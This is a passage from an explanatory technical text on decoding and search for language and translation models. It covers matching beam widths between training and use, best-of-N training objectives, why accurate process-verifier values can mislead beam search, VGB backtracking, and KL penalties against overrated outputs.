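| Beam of 11 | 26.9 | 34.4 | 34.9 |

The network trained with a beam of 2 was the best for greedy search and the worst of the three search-trained networks at the other widths. A team that trained with a beam of 2 and then widened the beam to 10 would have seen BLEU drop slightly, and might have concluded that more search was useless. But retraining with a beam of 11 would have raised BLEU by 4.6 points.

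The method also raised BLEU from 24.0 to 26.4 at width 5 in a small German–English translation task. But training with a beam of 6 processed only 1,458 tokens a second, compared with 13,038 for ordinary training. The method also failed from a random start, so the researchers began with ordinary training and gradually widened the beam.

Daumé and Marcu had earlier found that results depended similarly on matching the beam widths in training and use, in a system that labelled parts of speech and phrases together. With a beam of 1 in both, the F1 score was 93.9. With a beam of 1 in training and 5 in use, or the reverse, it fell to 92.8 or 90.5, though the paper's text and table differ on which score belongs to which setup. At widths of 10 or more, matching hardly mattered. They suggest, without proof, that a mismatch is harmless once search errors do no more harm than scoring errors.

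Language models that make many attempts need a different kind of match. If a single attempt is right with probability p, training for at least one success in N attempts means minimising −ln[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] instead of the usual −ln p. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the pressure to raise p by

w = N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

For N = 16, w is about 0.93 when p = 0.01, 0.40 when p = 0.1 and 0.0002 when p = 0.5. Training then concentrates on questions that the model rarely answers correctly, because sixteen attempts are already almost certain to solve the others. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives its training objectives from the planned search, and notes that N = 1 gives the ordinary objective. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics and found that it limited the overconfidence caused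 by ordinary training. If the training objective doesn't match the search, further training can reduce the gain from making more attempts. The matched objective relies on being able to recognise the right answer among the N attempts, so it suits a system with a reliable checker better than one that has to return its first attempt.

### Accurate values that mislead a beam search

A process verifier rates unfinished outputs so that a search can drop unpromising ones early. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail even when these ratings contain no error. In the paper's example, each rating is the unfinished output's value, meaning the average reward it would earn if the base model completed it at random. Developers often use these values because they can estimate them by averaging the rewards of many completions.

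Take outputs of 20 binary digits, with a base model that chooses each digit by tossing a fair coin. The rewards are:

- 1/512 if the first digit is 1, whatever follows;
- 1 if the first digit is 0 and the last ten digits are all 0;
- 0 otherwise.

After a first digit of 0, a random completion earns the reward of 1 once in 1,024 times, so the value is 1/1,024. After a first digit of 1, the value is 1/512. Beam search therefore ranks every beginning that starts with 1 above every beginning that starts with 0, and this order holds for the first ten digits. By then, 512 beginnings start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. The search has dropped all the best outputs and returns one with a reward of 1/512.

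This is a search error by the comparison test, because a string of 20 zeros earns 1. But the usual repair, a wider beam, works badly. In the same problem with 100 digits, the beam would have to be wider than 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Better training of the values would not help either, since they are already exact. They measure the average reward over completions, while beam search needs the highest reward that any completion could earn. Greedy search would succeed with those highest rewards as its values, but random completions are a poor way to estimate them.

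The other repair is to keep the values and change the search. Suppose the system chooses each digit at random, with a probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the result. The first digit is then 0 with probability

(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1/512) = 1/3.

If the first digit is 0, choosing a 1 from the eleventh digit onwards has a value of zero, so the system always chooses 0 there and earns the full reward. The average reward is at least 1/3 however long the output is, and the best of ten runs earns a reward of 1 about 98% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search does better on some other problems, so this example doesn't justify abandoning it in general.

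### Backtracking when the values are wrong

Sampling by value can also fail, because small errors in the values can build up over a long output. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the system should write random strings of the letters *a* and *b*, but the values are too high after every *a*. If they are 10% too high, the system chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The bias is hardly noticeable in ten letters, but 10,000 letters will contain about 5,240 *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the correct average of 5,000.

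Values can also lag behind. If they register the effect of a choice only one step later, they give no help in making the choice, but they do reveal afterwards whether it was a good one. The researchers' remedy, called VGB, uses this information by sometimes erasing the last token. From an unfinished output, each possible next token has a weight equal to its probability under the base model times the value of the extended output. Erasing the last token has a weight equal to the current value. The system picks a move in proportion to these weights. (In the version that the researchers analyse, it also stays where it is half the time.)

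Suppose the current value is 0.2 and there are two equally probable next tokens, leading to values of 0.1 and 0.3. Their weights are 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.2. The weight for going back is also 0.2, so the system is equally likely to go forward or back. If the next values are instead 0.02 and 0.06, the forward weights add up to only 0.04. The last choice now looks like a mistake, and the system erases it 83% of the time.

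With these weights, every move between two outputs has the same overall weight in both directions, so in the long run the system visits each finished output in proportion to its base probability times its value. If the values of finished outputs are exact, errors in the intermediate values affect only how long the process takes, not these proportions. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the intermediate values are within a constant factor of the truth, the time grows roughly as the cube of the output's length, and that a modified version can reduce this to the square. The guarantee is weaker when the values are accurate only on average.

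The experiments compared backtracking with sampling by value alone. In the task with *a*'s and *b*'s, with values learned from data, backtracking came closer to the correct distribution, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, wrote tests for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, a difference of about two standard errors, but did not clearly change the variety of the tests. When the same model had to write English without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged the text more coherent with backtracking over a broad range of settings. These gains mostly required more computation. The models were small and the outputs short, so the experiments are better evidence for the theory than for how much a large system would benefit.

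### Limiting the search on purpose

If a score is reliable for ordinary outputs but too high for a few strange ones, a team can keep the search away from the strange ones instead of repairing the score. It can stop at the amount of search that gave the best quality on held-out tasks, restrict outputs to a sensible length or format, or penalise outputs that have low probability under a trusted model.

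The penalty usually takes the form

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the trusted distribution of outputs, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(S(y)/β). A small β corresponds to a hard search for reward.

Suppose the trusted model produces a good answer half the time and a poor one nearly all the rest of the time. Good answers get a reward of 1 and poor ones get 0. Once in a million times, the model produces a worthless answer that gets a reward of 3 because of a fault in the score.

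| β | Good answer | Poor answer | Overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | less than 0.01% | 99.9% |

With a moderate penalty, the system gets most of the benefit of the score and almost never returns the overrated answer. The team doesn't need to know what the fault is, only that the trusted model rarely produces the outputs it affects. But lowering the penalty strength β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a good system useless, so the team has to choose β by testing output quality. The penalty also doesn't help with overrated answers that the trusted model produces often.

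Limits of this kind require few resources, and they can work better than the alternatives available at the time. In the translation experiments, for example, the system avoided the empty translations that exact search returned by using a narrow beam. A constraint on the output can go further than the other limits because it removes outputs known to be bad and still allows a thorough search of the rest. Wiseman and Rush raised BLEU on the word-ordering test data from 33.2 to 34.3 at width 5 by allowing only unused words from the shuffled sentence during training as well as in use.

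In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne object to relying on a limited search. They conclude that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they call highly unsatisfactory. The score still ranks an empty translation first, and the system avoids it only because the search is too weak to find it. A faster computer or a better search algorithm can therefore make the translations worse. Limiting the search also gives developers less reason to find out why the model underrates complete translations.

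Their results with length normalisation show the trade-off in adjusting the score instead. Widening the beam from 10 to 30 lowered BLEU by 0.3 points without normalisation and made no difference with it, but normalisation lowered BLEU by 0.7 points at width 10. Stahlberg and Byrne warn that such adjustments often need retuning for each beam width, though this one did not. A team that will never change its beam has little reason to accept the lower BLEU, but one that expects to upgrade its search would do well to accept it.
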